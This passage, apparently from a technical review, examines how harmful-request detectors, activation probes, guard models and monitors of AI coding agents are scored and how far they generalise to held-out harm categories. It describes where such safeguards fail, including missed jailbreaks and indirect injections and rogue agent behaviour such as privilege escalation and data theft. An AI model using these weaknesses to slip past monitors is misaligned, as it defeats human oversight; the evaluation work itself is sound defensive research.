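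Saito and Rehmsmeier reached the same view from simulations. They built two classifiers with the same ROC-AUC, 0.8, but one ranked more positives at the very top. That one had the higher PR-AUC, both with equal numbers of positives and negatives and with ten times as many negatives. They also gave the example of a point on a ROC curve where a classifier detects 50% of positives and wrongly flags 16% of negatives. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, about three quarters of its flags are correct. With 10,000 negatives instead, only about a quarter are, though the ROC curve is unchanged. They then compared real programs that search for microRNA genes, using a test set of 111 genes and 13,444 other candidates. The program with the highest ROC-AUC, 0.886, had a PR-AUC of 0.054, while the one with the highest PR-AUC, 0.106, had a ROC-AUC of 0.772.

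McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the rule that rare positives call for PR-AUC. They rewrite the two areas so that they differ in one place:

ROC-AUC = 1 − E[ FPR(t) ]

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[ FPR(t) / flagged(t) ]

In both lines, t is the score of a randomly chosen harmful prompt, E is the average over those scores, and FPR(t) is the false-alarm rate with the threshold at t. The extra term, flagged(t), is the share of all prompts that score above t. That share is tiny when t is high, so dividing by it makes false alarms among the top-scoring prompts count for much more, whereas ROC-AUC weights all false alarms equally.

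The eight-prompt list has two places where a benign prompt sits directly above a harmful one, the first with scores of 0.90 and 0.80 and the second with scores of 0.60 and 0.40. Swapping either pair raises the ROC-AUC by one sixteenth, to 0.81. Swapping the upper pair raises the PR-AUC from 0.77 to 0.85, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.80. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that the higher correction always adds more. This is generally true of average precision, but there are occasional exceptions. For example, in a list that runs four benign, four harmful, one benign, one harmful from the top, the lower swap adds slightly more.

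They therefore argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter most, regardless of how rare the positives are. They recommend PR-AUC when false alarms are a serious problem and only the highest-scoring examples matter, as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs. They recommend ROC-AUC for comparisons with no particular use in mind, or where missing a positive is the worse error.

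They also show that PR-AUC can favour some groups over others. When positives are much rarer in one of two groups in a test set, the correction that raises overall PR-AUC most tends to be in the other group. Their proof assumes that the scores for the group with rarer positives are accurate probabilities. In a simulation with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, repeatedly choosing the ranking with the better PR-AUC improved results for the first group and worsened them for the second. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives, and the effect grew with the gap between the rates. This is a reason not to choose a harmful-request detector by its PR-AUC on a test set where half the prompts on one topic are fraud requests and a twentieth of those on another are self-harm requests.

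The two sides partly answer different questions. Davis and Goadrich recommend looking at the PR curve, while McDermott and colleagues object to using the area under it to choose the best model. McDermott and colleagues searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed PR-AUC was better for rare positives. Of these, 167 cited no source and 144 cited Davis and Goadrich, who never made that claim about the area. Luo and Gowda repeat the claim in their study of harmful replies, citing Davis and Goadrich along with Saito and Rehmsmeier. Saito and Rehmsmeier do defend the area as well as the curve.

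A chat company has to set a high threshold for its harmful-request detector, because a low one would make it refuse a great many ordinary users. The top of the ranking therefore matters a lot. McDermott and colleagues' reasoning favours ROC-AUC when misses can do serious harm, as they can here, but they assume a low threshold, which is practical for a cancer clinic that can follow up the false alarms. ROC-AUC gives the top of the ranking no special weight. PR-AUC does, but by an amount that depends on the harmful share chosen for the test set. The detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate measures performance in that region directly. For comparing one held-out category with another, ROC-AUC is safer than PR-AUC because it doesn't change with the harmful share.

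### Combining the folds

A test with ten held-out categories produces ten ROC-AUCs, but researchers usually want a single figure. They can pool all the scores and calculate one ROC-AUC. Suppose the harmful prompt scores 0.9 and the benign one 0.6 in one fold, and they score 0.5 and 0.2 in another. Each fold has a ROC-AUC of 1. The pooled scores form four harmful-benign pairs, and in one of them the harmful prompt (0.5) scores below the benign one (0.6), so the pooled ROC-AUC is 0.75.

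The loss comes entirely from comparing scores across folds. Each fold has its own detector, and the ten detectors' scores may be on different scales. With ten harmful and ten benign prompts per fold, the pool contains 10,000 harmful-benign pairs, and 9,000 of them compare scores from different detectors.

Pooling can also make results look better. Suppose one fold has harmful prompts scored 0.9 and 0.7 and a benign one scored 0.8, while another has a harmful prompt scored 0.3 and benign ones scored 0.4 and 0.1. Each fold has a ROC-AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing, but the pooled ROC-AUC is 0.67 because the fold with more harmful prompts also has higher scores overall. The risk is especially high when folds contain only harmful or only benign prompts, as many of Fomin's do.

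An operator applies one threshold to all traffic, so if held-out fraud prompts score low as a group, the detector will miss them at that threshold however well it separates them from benign fraud questions. A pooled figure reflects this effect and an average across folds does not, but the pooled figure also reflects accidental differences between the ten detectors. It is cleaner to set each fold's threshold from its own training data and report the resulting detection and false-alarm rates beside the ROC-AUC.

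Averaging the ten ROC-AUCs compares only scores from the same detector and gives each category equal weight. It can hide a serious failure, because nine categories at 0.95 and one at 0.55 average 0.91. Reporting the lowest ROC-AUC reveals the failure, but the lowest of ten results can be low by chance. If a detector's true ROC-AUC were 0.90 in all ten categories, and each fold had ten harmful and ten benign prompts, the lowest result would typically be about 0.79. Readers can only tell whether a category is weak or its result was low by chance if the paper gives every category's result, with its interval and number of prompts.

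### How much a small fold can tell

In 1982 Hanley and McNeil published a formula for the standard error of a ROC-AUC, which is the typical distance between the measured value and the one that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. With A for the ROC-AUC:

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / mn

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ estimates the chance that two random harmful prompts both outrank the same benign one, and Q₂ the chance that one harmful prompt outranks two benign ones. The formula needs them because the pairs overlap. Ten harmful and ten benign prompts make 100 pairs, but one badly scored prompt spoils up to ten of them at once. For a ROC-AUC of 0.90, the formula gives:

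| Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.023 |

A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. With 100 prompts of each kind, the interval is 0.86 to 0.94. With ten of each, the size of a JailbreakBench category, it runs from 0.76 to above 1, which is impossible and suggests that the approximation is poor at this sample size. With only ten harmful prompts, adding benign ones barely narrows the interval, although a threshold with a low false-alarm rate does require many benign prompts.

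Luo and Gowda's ROC-AUC of 0.670 on Gemma comes from four harmful cases and about 196 others. The formula gives it a standard error of 0.15, so the detector could be very good or no better than guessing.

Hanley and McNeil's Q₁ and Q₂ assume that the scores follow a particular distribution, while the 1988 method of DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson uses the scores directly. For each harmful prompt, it calculates the share of benign prompts that score lower. On the eight-prompt list these shares are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.042. For each benign prompt, it calculates the share of harmful prompts that score higher. These are 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.125. Dividing each variance by four, the number of prompts behind it, and adding the results gives a variance of 0.042 for the ROC-AUC. The square root is a standard error of 0.20, so we can learn almost nothing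 about the detector from the measured ROC-AUC of 0.75.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap does the same job by simulation and works for any measure, including PR-AUC, an average over categories or a detection rate. The basic version keeps the detector and its scores fixed:

1. Draw m harmful prompts at random from the m in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
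2. Draw n benign prompts from the n benign ones in the same way.
3. Calculate the measure on this resample.
4. Repeat several thousand times, sort the results, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains is a 95% interval.

Drawing the two classes separately is called stratifying. Without it, the share of harmful cases changes from one resample to the next, and PR-AUC changes with it. In a test set with four harmful cases out of 200, nearly 2% of unstratified resamples would contain no harmful cases, so PR-AUC could not be calculated for them.

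A bootstrap only resamples the prompts already in the test set. If all ten harmful prompts in a fold score higher than all ten benign ones, every resample has a ROC-AUC of 1 and the interval runs from 1 to 1, which is far too narrow. By comparison, an exact 95% interval for the detection rate extends down to 69% when a detector catches ten out of ten harmful prompts.

Very small groups can also produce intervals too wide to use. Howard and colleagues measured how often a refusal-related feature of the model was active in replies that opened with a refusal and in replies that didn't. Only three of the 40 replies to held-out prompts lacked a refusal opening. The difference between the two groups was 11.5 percentage points, with a bootstrap interval from −37.8 to 39.9.

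### Choosing what to resample

What the interval covers depends on what the tester draws.

| Drawn with replacement | Source of chance that the interval covers |
|---|---|
| Single prompts | Which prompts the test set happened to include |
| Groups of related prompts | The same, when some prompts are copies or twins of others |
| The same prompts for two detectors | Which prompts happened to favour one detector over the other |
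| Whole categories | Which kinds of harm the taxonomy happened to include |
| Training prompts, with a new detector each time | Which examples the detector happened to learn from |

Suppose a test set has ten harmful requests and four rewrites of each, 50 prompts in all. If scores for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.8, the 50 prompts carry about as much information as 12 unrelated ones. Resampling prompts individually would then make the bootstrap interval about half as wide as it should be. Resampling whole groups, each containing an original and its rewrites, corrects this. Benign twins should stay in the same group as their harmful partners. If both scores rise and fall with the topic, keeping them together usually makes the interval a little narrower.

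**Differences between detectors.** *AERIC* reports a ROC-AUC of 0.714 (interval 0.684 to 0.743) for its monitor and 0.683 (0.651 to 0.713) for the guard model Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same 1,094 dialogues. The overlap between the intervals doesn't settle whether the monitor is better, because a dialogue that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by calculating both ROC-AUCs on each resampled set of dialogues and recording the difference.

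The published intervals give a rough idea of what this would show. If the two detectors' errors were uncorrelated, the interval for the difference would be about −0.01 to 0.07, which includes zero. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 0.001 to 0.06, which just excludes zero. The paper gives no paired differences, so its evidence that the monitor beats this guard on these dialogues is weaker than the same data could have provided. The guard's PR-AUC is slightly higher than the monitor's, at 0.641 compared with 0.634.

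Howard and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.937 over their ten categories, with a bootstrap interval from 0.926 to 0.948. Seven of the ten categories fall outside that interval, with harassment lowest at 0.889 and hate highest at 0.972. The interval applies to the average over these ten categories, not to the score on an eleventh. Resampling the ten published category scores gives a slightly wider interval for the average, about 0.92 to 0.95. If an eleventh category resembled these ten, a rough 95% range for its ROC-AUC would be 0.87 to 1.00.

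Even that range depends on treating the categories as a random sample of harms, which they aren't, because the people who write a taxonomy choose harms they already know about. Ten categories is also a small number to resample. Resampling whole categories still suits a held-out-category test best, because the test is meant to show how a detector handles harms outside the list. Resampling only the prompts leaves out variation between categories, which is how Fomin could report a tight interval for a pooled result even though accuracy varied widely between held-out datasets.

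The intervals so far treat the trained detector as fixed, but a different sample of training prompts or a different random seed would produce a different detector. To include this variation, the tester has to resample the training prompts by group and repeat the whole fold each time, including the choice of settings. A few hundred repetitions are practical for a logistic probe on JailbreakBench. For a fine-tuned guard model, only three or five runs with different seeds may be practical. The paper should then list each run's result separately, since five runs are too few for a percentile interval.

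### How recent papers state their intervals

*AERIC* is unusually clear about its bootstrap intervals. It gives a 95% interval for both areas, for every detector on both of its benchmarks, and states that the intervals come from resampling test examples with the trained monitor and chat model held fixed, so they leave out variation from retraining and random seeds. Its headline gains need more careful reading. The paper trained two versions of the monitor, one for each of two chat models, and on each benchmark it compares the better version with the best guard. The 3.3-point gain in ROC-AUC on the dialogues and the 3.6-point gain on the advice come from different versions.

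Howard and colleagues give an interval for their average ROC-AUC, but not for their average PR-AUC of 0.828 or for any single category. They report the number of positive prompts in each category, so a reader can estimate standard errors with Hanley and McNeil's formula. For suicide and self-harm, which has a ROC-AUC of 0.949 on 38 positives, the standard error is about 0.025. A control with shuffled labels scored 0.497, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The equivalent baseline for their average PR-AUC would be about 0.15, the average share of positives. Their probe was trained on all ten categories, so none of these figures measures performance on a new kind of harm.

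Luo and Gowda report bootstrap intervals for how often each chat model produced harmful replies, but not for their detector's ROC-AUCs or PR-AUCs. They also compare classifiers trained on one model's replies and tested on another's. On Gemma's replies, a classifier trained on DistilGPT-2's replies had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, and one trained on a small Qwen model's replies had 0.52. They interpret such gaps as evidence about which signals carry over between models. But that test set has four harmful cases, so the standard errors are about 0.13 and 0.15, and the gap of 0.30 could easily be chance.

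## Experiments that leave a harm category out of training

The experiments closest to a held-out-category test give conflicting results. One activation probe missed more than half of the direct harmful test requests when its training data contained none. A small text classifier performed almost as well on three of four harm topics when they were left out of training as it did after training on them. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the experiments left out, which benign prompts they used and how they scored the detector.

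### Leaving out datasets and attack families

Fomin ran the largest of these experiments, on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main detector was a logistic-regression probe on the activations of Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 8B. In five-fold cross-validation, where every dataset supplies both training and test prompts, the probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and pooled the scores, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.912. The chance that a random malicious prompt scores below a random benign one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

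The loss varied with the language model and the dataset. Probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B lost 8.0 points of ROC-AUC, and those on two small Qwen models from Alibaba lost 15.4 and 16.5. Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training with accuracy when that dataset was left out. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one collection of jailbreaks and instruction overrides, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another collection of manipulative prompts. On the held-out dataset InjecAgent, where the attacker hides instructions in the output of an AI agent's tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

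Pooling scores from different folds probably explains some of the fall to 0.912, but it can't explain all of it. Six datasets contain both malicious and benign prompts, so each has a ROC-AUC computed from a single detector's scores, and these ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

Fomin then left out whole families of datasets, with these accuracies:

| Family | One dataset left out at a time | Whole family left out |
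|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Only the direct requests show a large drop. They come from two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts produce similar activations, so keeping one in training helps the probe with the other. The help is uneven, though, since the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Related data can even hurt detection, which rose by 9.9 points on one set of emails with hidden instructions when the other two injection datasets were also left out of training.

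These are attack families, so the fall to 44.6% doesn't measure how the probe handles a new kind of harm. The training data still included WildJailbreak, which wraps harmful requests in role-play, such as a conversation between two fictional bots about how to make botulinum toxin. The probe was therefore trained on disguised dangerous requests and tested on plainly stated ones. It may have learned to detect the disguise, since nearly all the malicious prompts left in training used some kind of trick.

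### How much the probe relied on the source of a prompt

A classifier can identify a prompt's dataset from its activations far more often than the 5.6% expected by chance, but the harmfulness probe might not use that information. To find out, Fomin identified the 16 directions in the 4,096-dimensional activation space that best separate the datasets, removed them from every prompt's activations, and repeated the held-out tests.

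Deleting those 16 directions lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points overall, whereas accuracy should have stayed the same or improved if they carried only irrelevant formatting. Deleting 16 random directions changed it by about 0.02. The effect on individual datasets was much larger, with detection rising by 21.4 points on the emails with hidden instructions and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The probe also had 9.2% of its weight in the original 16 directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance.

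The probe therefore uses features that identify datasets, and some of these features also help it recognise attacks. This is unsurprising, since any feature that identifies a prompt as a tool output from InjecAgent is also evidence of a likely injection.

A second analysis used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, each meant to represent one concept. Fomin trained a classifier on these features and checked how far each feature's weight shrank when a dataset left the training set:

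retention of feature j = the lowest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

A feature with a retention near 1 matters regardless of which datasets are present. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The cutoff is arbitrary, and on Llama the share of shortcuts ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

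Removing the 14 shortcut features changed the average ROC-AUC by only 0.1 points because other features took over their role, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the loss. Seven standard remedies also had little effect, changing held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. They included giving small datasets more weight and training the probe's inputs to keep an adversary from identifying which dataset they came from.

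### Four missing topics in WildGuardMix

A test by Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did remove kinds of harm. Their detector is a small text classifier built on DeBERTa, a language model that reads text but does not chat. It labels a prompt safe or unsafe and also marks the words that explain the label. They trained it on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts in which each unsafe prompt has a topic label. They then picked four topics at random, deleted every training example with those labels, and trained a second model on what remained. Both models took the same test, with these F1 scores:

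| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without the four |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |
| False or misleading information | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |

Removing all four topics at once is a harder test than removing them one at a time, so the three stable scores are encouraging. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the model learns general signs of an unsafe request and does not depend on words tied to each topic.

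However, they give no false-alarm rate for the model trained without the four topics. They do test models trained on whole datasets for false alarms, using XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The model of the same size trained on all of WildGuardMix wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless questions. The rate for the model trained without the four topics could be higher or lower.

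F1 can't fill this gap. It combines precision P and detection rate d in one number, F1 = 2Pd / (P + d). In WildGuardMix, as Islam and Surdeanu describe it, only unsafe prompts have topic labels, so the test set for a topic probably contains no safe prompts at all. In that case precision is always 100%, and the score depends on the detection rate alone:

F1 = 2d / (1 + d)

On this reading, the F1 scores for copyright correspond to detection rates of 77% with the topic in training and 45% without it, a bigger loss than the table suggests. A model that flagged every prompt it received would score 100% on all four topics. (The discussion in the paper calls the 62.2% an accuracy, in which case the detection rate would be 62%.)

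The labelling could also have made harmful copyright requests harder to detect. If safe prompts have no topic label, harmless questions about copyright stayed in training and biased the detector towards "safe", as benign twins do when a tester leaves them in.

WildGuardMix has a second misinformation topic, covering material harm caused by spreading it, which stayed in training. The model that scored 98.9% on misleading information had therefore trained on a closely related topic. No topic on the list is that closely related to copyright. Copyright requests also tend to lack the hostile or deceptive language of the other three topics, which may be why the general signs of harm didn't help detect them.

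The paper gives neither intervals for these scores nor the number of prompts for each topic. Four topics are too few to show how often such failures happen. If the topics were a random sample of all harm topics, one failure in four would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 81%.

### Probes tested on XSTest and BeaverTails

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied whether language models of different designs represent refusal in the same way. As part of that work, they trained and tested activation probes using XSTest's harmless but alarming questions and the unsafe prompts that resemble them. XSTest sorts its unsafe prompts into eight categories. For each category, they trained a probe on the other seven and measured its ROC-AUC on the one left out.

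The probe on Falcon-Mamba 7B, a model without the attention mechanism most chat models use, averaged 0.95. It scored lowest on discrimination, at 0.78, and averaged about 0.97 on the other seven categories. Some XSTest categories, such as homonyms and figurative language, are ways a word can mislead rather than kinds of harm. Holding out homonyms therefore tests whether the probe can handle a new form of ambiguity. Discrimination is closer to a real harm category, so its low score is more relevant than the average.

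They also trained a probe on Llama's activations and transferred it to Falcon-Mamba by rotating one model's activation space to align with the other's. The transferred probe had the same average and a similar lowest score, 0.75 on discrimination. The two probes' scores across the eight categories had a correlation of 0.99. The difficulty therefore isn't specific to one language model, although both probes were trained on the same prompts, and a flaw in those prompts could affect both.

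Bosco and Srinivasan repeated the transfer on BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 harm categories. The transferred probe had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the held-out categories. In all 14 folds it beat a control whose rotation came from mismatched prompts and whose ROC-AUC averaged 0.51. These results are good evidence for the rotation but weaker evidence that probes can detect new harms, because a perfect score suggests that the harmful and benign prompts were easy to tell apart for other reasons.

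A third test shows how leaving out a category affects the share of harmful prompts a detector catches. The researchers drew a small number of labelled prompts from seven XSTest categories and found the direction in Falcon-Mamba's activations from the average benign prompt to the average harmful one. They scored prompts from the eighth category by their position along that direction. They did this with 15 random draws for each category.

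| Labelled prompts from other categories | ROC-AUC on the held-out category |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.87 |

On prompts like those in its training data, the same method had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 with only four labels. On a missing category, extra labels from the other categories helped at first, but a finer set of measurements showed that the improvement levelled off after about 24 labels. With 64 labels, the detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 on the missing category, but it caught only 62.8% of the harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 57.9% at a rate of 1%.

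A direction transferred from Llama did better, catching 74.2% at the 5% rate. Bosco and Srinivasan state that neither method had seen the held-out category, but they attribute the gain to Llama's direction drawing on categories that the small set of labels did not cover. If Llama's labels included the held-out category, the 74.2% does not come from a strict held-out test, though the 62.8% is unaffected.

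The intervals treat the eight categories as the independent units. With 64 labels, the transferred direction's advantage in ROC-AUC is 0.046 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.080). Treating all 120 runs as independent would have given an interval of 0.035 to 0.057, about a third as wide.

### Rogue coding agents

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that watch AI coding agents and judge a series of actions instead of a single request. They sorted rogue behaviour into six categories, including data theft, privilege escalation (an agent giving itself more access than its task allows) and supply-chain attacks (slipping malicious code into software that others will install). Their best monitor was GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI chat model, given a prompt that described the categories with examples. For the leave-one-category-out test, they deleted one category's examples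 from that prompt and did no retraining.

Felicia and colleagues scored the monitor by its early intervention rate, which is the share of flagged rogue runs in which the first flag comes at the first rogue step or within the next three. The rate was 0.59 with all the examples in place and between 0.55 and 0.59 with a category's examples missing. They conclude that the monitor generalises well across categories.

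The early intervention rate alone can't support that conclusion, because it excludes rogue runs that the monitor never flags. Even with all the examples, the monitor missed 38% of rogue runs on this test set. If deleting the data-theft examples had made it miss half of the data thefts, its early intervention rate could still have stayed the same.

The comparison also uses the wrong baseline. Felicia and colleagues subtract each result from the average over all categories instead of from the same category's rate with its examples included. Categories differ a lot in difficulty. On a separate set of 216 runs with no examples left out, the rate was 0.72 for privilege escalation and 1.00 for supply-chain attacks. The actual drop for supply-chain attacks could therefore be much larger than the 0.04 they report.

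They report bigger drops for a monitor that searches for 847 fixed text patterns, with category rates from 0.12 to 0.24 against an overall rate of 0.26, and call it brittle. But this monitor has no training examples to remove. If its patterns stayed the same, the average of its six category rates, weighted by the number of detections, would equal the overall rate, so they could not all fall below it. The figures must come from conditions that aren't comparable, so they are little evidence of how fixed patterns handle a new category.

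The prompt's general instructions mattered more than any one category's examples. When the researchers replaced the whole prompt with a bare question about whether the step was safe, the early intervention rate fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Deleting one category's examples apparently left its description in place, so the prompt still specified what the monitor should look for.

### Guard models that read a written policy

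Some guard models rely on such descriptions by design. Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one such model, RSafe, on 18 harm categories. The guard receives a prompt and a list of policies, reasons about whether the prompt breaks any of them, and gives a verdict. Each training prompt is labelled with the correct verdict but not with any reasoning. The guard makes several attempts at each prompt, and each attempt earns one reward for using the required format and another if its verdict matches the label. Training then favours attempts that earned more than the average for that prompt.

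Zheng and colleagues report that giving RSafe a new policy at test time improves its protection in new categories without further training.

Supplying a definition changes which answer is correct. For example, a request to download Netflix shows without paying breaks no listed policy if the list covers only violence and weapons, so the correct verdict is "safe". The correct verdict becomes "unsafe" if the list includes copyright. A strict held-out-category test would count flagging this request as a success even though the guard had never received a copyright policy and its own instructions would make the flag a false alarm.

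To find out whether the definition made the difference, a tester should run the same prompts with the copyright policy, without it, and with an unrelated policy in its place. The prompts should include benign ones on the same topic, such as how to cancel a Netflix subscription. A guard that flags the piracy request in all three cases already treated it as harmful without the definition. If adding the copyright policy makes a guard flag both the piracy request and the cancellation question, the guard is reacting to the topic.

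Even a good result would only estimate how well a company can respond as soon as it writes a new policy, not what the guard would have caught before then.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, did the reverse, hiding the definition and keeping the examples. They trained a guard model that judges text, images or both together, using about 87,000 examples in 28 subcategories of harm. During training they randomly deleted categories from the list in the guard's instructions. When the correct category was missing, the guard had to report that nothing on the list fitted and propose a name for the category. The reward was higher the closer that name was in meaning to a set of synonyms for the correct category's name.

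Yu and colleagues report improvements of 52.6% in detecting risks outside the list and 64.8% in describing them. Neither figure measures detection of a harm that was new to the guard. A category removed from the list for one training example remains on it for others, so the guard trains on every kind of harm in the collection. In their reward scheme, recognizing that no listed category fits is also a separate task from deciding whether the content is unsafe. They also tested the guard on category lists from four other benchmarks, but three of those benchmarks had supplied training data.

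The two kinds of information, examples and definitions, give four possible tests:

| | Definition supplied | No definition supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in training | Ordinary test of a guard model | Yu and colleagues' missing-category task |
| No examples in training | New policy for a guard such as RSafe | Strict held-out-category test |

### New categories compared with new datasets

Detectors' scores often drop more on a new dataset than on a new category within a familiar one. Islam and Surdeanu trained the same classifier on three datasets and tested each version on WildGuardMix. The version trained on WildGuardMix itself had an F1 score of 86.9%. The version trained on AEGIS 2.0, another collection of safe and unsafe prompts, scored 75.6%, and the one trained on ToxicChat, which comes from real chatbot conversations, scored 66.7%. These drops of 11 and 20 points are for the whole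 test set. By comparison, removing four topics from the WildGuardMix training data changed the scores on three of them by about a point at most.

Different wording is part of the reason, but the collections also follow different rules about what counts as unsafe. Fewer than 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe, so a classifier trained on it learns from relatively few harmful examples. Some kinds of harm may also be common in one collection and rare or absent in another.

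The coding-agent monitor's results also varied more with the choice of test set than with the deletion of a category's examples. Its early intervention rate was 0.59 on the set that Felicia and colleagues used for the category test and 0.89 on their separate set of 216 runs. Its false-alarm rate was 36.4% on the first set and 5.6% on the second. A change of 0.02 from deleting a category's examples is hard to interpret when results differ this much between test sets.

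A detector can therefore pass a held-out-category test within one dataset and still miss the same kind of harm in prompts from another source. The three stable scores on WildGuardMix may partly reflect a style the held-out prompts share with the rest of the dataset.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Test | Related harmful material still available | Benign cases in the test | Measure |
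|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin, direct requests | Similar harms inside jailbreaks | None | Detection rate at one threshold |
| Islam and Surdeanu | Other topics, including a second one on misinformation | Probably none | F1 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan, XSTest | Seven other categories | Harmless prompts that sound harmful | ROC-AUC and detection at fixed false-alarm rates |
| Felicia and colleagues | Examples of five other categories, and apparently a description of the missing one | None that affect the score | Promptness among detected cases |

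The large losses tend to occur when the training data contains nothing very similar to the held-out category. Copyright had no close neighbour in WildGuardMix, while misleading information had one and lost nothing. Fomin's probe performed much better on direct requests when one of the two datasets stayed in training. This explanation fits the results but was formed after they were known. To test it properly, a researcher would measure how similar each held-out category is to its nearest training category before running the experiment, then check whether that similarity predicts the loss.

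Bosco and Srinivasan's transferred probe had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on BeaverTails and averaged 0.95 on XSTest, where the benign prompts are written to resemble the harmful ones.

The 44.6% for direct requests is a detection rate at a threshold of 0.5. The two datasets contain no benign prompts, so it's unclear whether the probe scored the requests it missed below ordinary benign prompts, or above them but just under the threshold. A better threshold would fix only the second problem.

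**Detector type and prior training.** All of these detectors use models that had already been trained on other data. GPT-4.1-mini's training covered data theft and malicious software before anyone wrote the monitor's prompt, so deleting a few examples removed little of the relevant information. The DeBERTa classifier had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, yet it still recognised violence without any labelled examples of it, perhaps because it had already learned from general text which words are associated with injury and threats.

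A detector may not use all the relevant knowledge in its underlying model. Llama 3.1 8B has had safety training, and Llama Guard 3, the guard model Meta built from it, flagged 97.4% of the direct requests in Fomin's collection. The probe on Llama 3.1's activations, trained without direct requests, caught fewer than half. A probe can only learn the distinctions present in its labelled examples, and the harmful examples here were mostly jailbreaks and injections. Training the same probe on the model before and after safety training, with the same category left out each time, would show how much safety training contributes, but none of these experiments included that comparison.

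## What detectors learn: shared signs of harm, trigger words and topics

A detector trained on fraud and violence can flag a malware request only if the request shares some feature with the fraud and violence prompts. That feature could be harm itself, however the language model represents it, an alarming word such as "steal", or a style of phrasing common to harm benchmarks. A detector that has learned only topics can flag the malware request only if malware is related to the topics in its training data. Researchers have looked for these features by examining the internals of language models and by rewriting prompts, and they have found some evidence for each.

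### Evidence for a signal shared across harms

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each narrow kind of harm, such as employment scams or racial hate. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. A linear probe gives each activation a weight, so its weights form a direction in activation space. If the different kinds of harm share a signal, the 55 directions should be nearly the same.

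To measure this, they put the 55 weight vectors in a matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁ to σ₅₅, which give the vectors' extent along successive perpendicular directions. The effective rank K is the number of directions needed to account for a share τ of the total:

K = the smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

With τ at 0.95, the probes had an effective rank of 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. By comparison, 55 perpendicular vectors of equal length would have an effective rank of 53.

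The shared direction may not represent harm, though, because the benign examples were always a handful of Alpaca instructions. Suppose each probe's direction is the average harmful activation minus the average benign one. The direction for kind k is then s + dₖ, where s is the mean difference over all 55 kinds of harm and dₖ is the part specific to kind k. The effective rank is 1 whenever the squared length of s is at least 19 times the average squared length of the dₖ. But s includes everything that separates these harmful prompts as a group from the Alpaca instructions, including their length, source and phrasing.

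Other results from Shah and colleagues suggest that s contains more than harm. They combined the 55 probes by taking the highest score, and accuracy averaged 65% on HarmBench and school maths problems, compared with 90% on new prompts like those in training. They also ranked words by how strongly they activated each probe. At one layer, the top ten words for weapons included "terrorism" but also "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield". Nine of those ten words were also in the top ten for data theft at a nearby layer. The two probes had evidently learned many of the same features, many of which had little to do with weapons or data theft.

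Orgad and colleagues found a component shared across harms by removing weights from the language model. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on a harmful reply, which estimates how much less likely the reply would become if that weight were zero. They set the most important weights to zero, except any that mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed at most about one weight in 100,000. Removing weights chosen from malware replies also substantially reduced the model's ability to produce hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The malware weights overlapped considerably with those for physical harm, but weights for harmful replies barely overlapped with those for trivia questions.

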